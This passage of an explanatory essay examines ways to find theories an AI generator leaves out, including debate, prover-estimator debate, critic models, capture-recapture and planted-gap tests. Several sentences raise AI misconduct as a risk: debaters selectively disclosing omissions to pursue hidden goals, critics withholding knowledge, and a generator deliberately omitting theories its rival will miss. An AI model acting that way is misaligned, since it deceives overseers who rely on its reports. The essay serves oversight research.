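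In LawZero's mid-2026 design, the terms come from natural language, so the starting vocabulary is about as large as it could be. But a new mechanism has no name at first, so the Explainer would have to describe it with a longer phrase, which the prior penalizes. Letting the generator coin terms would shorten such descriptions, but it would also let the generator decide which theories are short, unless the developers count each definition toward the theory's length.

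A coined term can hide an alternative even if its definition is exact. Suppose the generator writes "the alarm sounds in normal operation", and defines normal operation as running on mains power or with the battery above 20%. The sentence is clear, and it is true even if the alarm always fails on a low battery. An engineer who doesn't look up the definition will probably think the sentence covers low batteries. A strict format that rules out vague entries would still allow this one.

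A program can expose the gap by replacing each coined term with its definition and requiring every theory to make a prediction for every combination of conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions (new firmware, unplugged with a low battery, and restarting) give eight combinations. The theory about normal operation makes no prediction for the four that include being unplugged with a low battery. But if the format has no basic term for the battery, the program cannot check those combinations.

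## Whether rival generators find what one leaves out

An engineer who can't think of the alarm theory can ask a second theory generator for its own list. If that list includes "it silences the alarm when the battery is low", the engineer only has to judge that theory, and people are better at judging theories than thinking of them. This fails if the second generator leaves out the same theory as the first.

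### Matching two lists

Comparing or merging two lists requires working out which entries are the same theory. In the small grammar for alarm failures, a program can do this because every theory is a set of conditions. In plain English, a person or a language model has to decide whether "the buzzer stays quiet once the charge runs down" expresses the alarm theory. If both lists use the same language, description length is also measured the same way for every theory, so an estimator can score the merged list with a single prior.

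A matching program can wrongly count the alarm theory as a duplicate of a vague entry, which discards what the second generator added. It can also miss a real match, and that causes trouble too. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) report that one of them deleted a definition called thzero from a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a text search had found no use of it. The search had missed a use written as V.thzero, and the deletion broke the proof's build.

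### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers they couldn't work out themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Each system therefore has an incentive to reveal what the other leaves out.

In the firmware case, the first system would list its two theories and put the risk at 1.4%. Its opponent would name the alarm theory. The first system might reply that no log shows the alarm failing, and the opponent might answer that no log covers the new firmware on a low battery. The judge can settle that by searching the logs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a judge settles a dispute about a large code change by checking which version of a library is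 in use. In both cases, the judge checks a narrow claim that someone else has stated.

The opponent's reward has to depend on how much the missing theory matters. If naming any omission were enough to win, the opponent could always win with a trivial one, such as a theory about the screen's brightness. A better rule would score the new theory and reward the opponent for how much it changes the estimate. The alarm theory raises the estimate by 11.7 percentage points and the brightness theory by almost nothing.

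If the opponent has the same blind spot, it won't propose the alarm theory, and the judge may trust the first list more because it survived a debate. An opponent may also have its own goals. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters who follow the rules can still pursue hidden objectives through what they disclose. For example, an opponent could point out one real omission and keep quiet about another.

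### When nobody can find the flaw

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose a debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which one to attack. The same can happen with theories, when an anomaly suggests that a list is incomplete but nobody can name what is missing.

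Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate to deal with this. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim until a person can check what remains. The prover gets a larger reward for identifying a larger error, but only if it gets the direction right. The estimator is also rewarded for winning, unlike the neutral one that Fornasiere and colleagues describe.

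In the prime-number example, if one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability. The prover hasn't located the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten, the estimator is next off by about one point. The prover gains very little, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

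Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with moderately more computing power than the prover can, on average, stop the prover from profiting from wrong answers. An honest prover can also win, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. The proof was first published with an incorrect definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects.

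The paper's example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The claim that a list of theories is complete is much less stable. Suppose a prover splits it into ten subclaims, such as that the list omits no serious theory about the battery and none about the network link. One false subclaim makes the whole claim false. If exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it, each has only a 10% chance of being false, but the whole claim is certain to be false. So ρ is 10, the number of subclaims.

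Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the protocol to take much less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is far smaller than the number of subclaims. Debate is therefore better suited to challenging a list by naming an omission than to proving that nothing is missing. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, so both systems could overlook the same danger on a rare question.

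### Critic models

A critic model has the simpler role of commenting on an answer, and a person decides what to do with the comments. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The study also found signs that the models omitted relevant knowledge from their critiques.

In a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, people preferred a model's critiques of faulty code to human ones in 63% of cases. Teams of a person and a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These models are now old, and current critics are probably better at finding faults in what they read.

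A language model that finds some faults may still miss many others. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how many security flaws language models could find in a program file. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files that had one flaw each, but only 46% in files that had nine. Almost all the flaws it reported were real, so a reader who checked them would have had no reason to suspect that more than half were missing.

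A critic may also be limited to what the generator has already produced. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that critics in AI research systems mostly reorder existing hypotheses. They cite an analysis in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding system for 1.5%. A critic allowed to add theories could do more, but a copy of the generator would probably omit the same ones.

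### Estimating how many theories both missed

Comparing two lists can also help estimate how many theories both leave out. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and check what share is marked.

Suppose one generator lists 40 good theories and another, working separately, lists 30. If 24 appear on both lists, the second generator found 60% of the first one's theories. If it finds 60% of all good theories, its 30 theories are 60% of the total, which must be 50:

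total ≈ first list × second list ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different theories, so about four are missing from both.

The formula assumes that the generators work independently and that every theory is equally easy to find. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), which applies the method to networks of causal claims, makes the same assumptions. The table shows what happens when they fail.

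| Situation | First list | Second list | Overlap | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good theories, all equally easy to find | 40 | 30 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| The same 50, and 50 more that neither generator can propose | 40 | 30 | 24 | 4 | 54 |
| 30 easy theories (each generator finds 90%) and 30 hard ones (20%) | 33 | 33 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| The first case, but a program fails to match four shared theories | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

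In the second row, a reader can't tell from the lists that the other 50 theories exist. The omissions in the third row can occur without a complete blind spot. Both generators find the easy theories, so their lists overlap heavily and look nearly complete, although they lack almost a third of the good theories.

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects a team of inspectors has missed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared such estimates with the true numbers of defects in requirements documents. The estimates were usually too low, sometimes substantially so with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommended a version of the method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture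 in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) found that most studies had evaluated the method and that there was little experience of using it in practice.

Bad theories, by contrast, raise the estimate, because a second generator is unlikely to repeat them. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a text search with a complete record of where a proof used each definition. Only 81.8% of the search's results were correct, and the estimated total was 1.22 (1 ÷ 0.818) times the true total. Anyone estimating the total should therefore reject bad theories before counting the overlap.

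These failures may not be visible in the result. Theodoro (2026) used the method to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of several incomplete logs (*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*). When records carried exact identifiers, the 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time. That rate fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in another when a program matched records by what they described. It fell to 19% in a simulation where logs lost a fifth more of the actions that another log couldn't record, yet the intervals were hardly any wider.

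In a test with real logging failures, a different kind of source helped far more than another similar one. Theodoro's interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs when the sources included a record of the system's final state, but in only 10 with activity logs alone. Two language models may be similar sources, like the two activity logs. A hospital might therefore learn more by comparing a generator's list with fault reports or test results from a spare pump than with another model's list.

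Like a random audit, this method counts theories without weighting them by posterior probability, so even a correct count doesn't show how much probability a guardrail should reserve for missing theories. The generators must also work separately. If the first sees the second's 30 theories and copies them, the overlap is complete and the estimated number missing is zero.

### Tests where evaluators know what is missing

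A planted-gap test compares a generator's list with a known set of good theories, as the tests on five-variable causal diagrams did. Engineers could do the same for pumps by putting known faults into many versions of the firmware. Testing many versions would help them tell a pattern of missed alarm faults from a single miss, which might be bad luck.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, built a problem that allows such a test from a published table of results for small neural networks. Each network has six connections, and each connection can carry one of five operations. Each hypothesis is that changing one connection helps more, or less, when a certain connection carries a certain operation. A program can check all 1,740 such hypotheses against the table, and 198 are true.

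Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each proposed ten hypotheses in each of 24 runs. Between 69% and 87% of their hypotheses were true, so a reader checking the lists would have found them fairly good. But out of about 240 hypotheses each, Sonnet proposed only eight interactions between two different connections that were both in use, Opus proposed six and GPT-6 Astra proposed none. Judging by the reported rates, about 80 of the 198 true hypotheses are of this type.

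Each run asked for only ten hypotheses, so the models had to omit most of the true ones, but that limit doesn't explain why models from two companies neglected the same type. Pooling their lists would have added few hypotheses of that type, and a large overlap between the lists would have made capture–recapture underestimate how many true hypotheses were missing.

The models could propose the neglected type when given other instructions. Sonnet, for example, drafted 30 hypotheses, then kept ten under a rule that favoured those it judged likely to be true but predicted other models would doubt. With this rule, the neglected type rose from 3% of its hypotheses to 20%, and 77% of the hypotheses of that type were true. Across all its hypotheses, the share that were true rose from 79% to 83%. Yang and Shi tested this rule fully with only one model on one table, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

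Rewarding novelty directly had a worse result. When an optimizer rewrote the instructions to raise a language-model judge's ratings of novelty and quality, the ratings rose, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46–68%. A rival generator rewarded this way might fill its list with false theories instead of the ones another generator left out.

A planted-gap test can miss omissions if evaluators use another language model to write the supposedly complete set of theories. That model may leave out the same theories as the generator, which then gets a perfect score. Using a program that enumerates every theory avoids this. Yang and Shi also warn that models may have seen their public tables during training, so a generator could do better on the test than on a new question.

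### How alike language models are

How much a second generator adds depends on how often the two omit the same theories. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication by measuring how often models choose the same wrong answer in two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a shared mistake needn't come from shared training. But models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

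*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, the best single model got 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A merged list of theories also needs only one generator to propose the missing theory, but the 98.4% is weak evidence that one would. On questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, whereas generators would have no set of options from which to guess the alarm theory.

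Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for shared mistakes that also applies to omissions. If two generators omit a theory with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ now stands for the correlation between their omissions, then

P(both omit it) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two generators each omit the alarm theory 20% of the time. If they are independent, both omit it 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between errors by models of the same family, which would raise the rate to 9.8%. They found 0.26 for models from different families, which would give 8.2%. Using a second generator that omits the theory only 10% of the time would help more than using one from a different family, lowering the rate to 6.3% even at a correlation of 0.36.

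Their own results are consistent with this. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. The models were judging claims, though, and their omissions may be more or less correlated than their errors in judgment.

Studies of open-ended answers are closer to theory generation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that more than 70 models gave strikingly similar answers to questions with no single right answer. It described two main groups of metaphors about time written by 25 of the models, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the models also made 36 other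 comparisons, many of them rare.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured similarity. That study used a program to score how close two texts were, and counted pairs above 0.8 as very similar. But 20–32% of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 because they answered the same question. Some extra similarity remained after the team allowed for this, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

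Bisht and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on scientific hypotheses. They gave 12 models about a hundred papers on materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. Ten hypotheses from one model were as varied as 2.9 completely different ones for the materials papers and 2.6 for the biology papers. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised these figures only to 3.6 and 3.1. The scores again depend on how similar the texts are, so they may understate the differences between hypotheses. For example, "the update restarts the alarm" and "the update silences the alarm" are similar sentences with very different consequences.

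*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found a similar pattern with 23 models in 13 languages. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. A second model therefore adds some variety, but less than one might expect from a different developer's model. Scoring each theory separately won't reveal how similar the theories are because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

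All these figures describe accidental similarity. If a generator omits theories to serve a goal, a rival from another developer is less likely to share that goal. But the generator might predict which theories its rival will miss. A rival that finds 80% of serious theories would catch 80% of omissions chosen at random, but none chosen from the 20% it misses. Developers could make that prediction harder by choosing the rival at random after the first generator has submitted its list.
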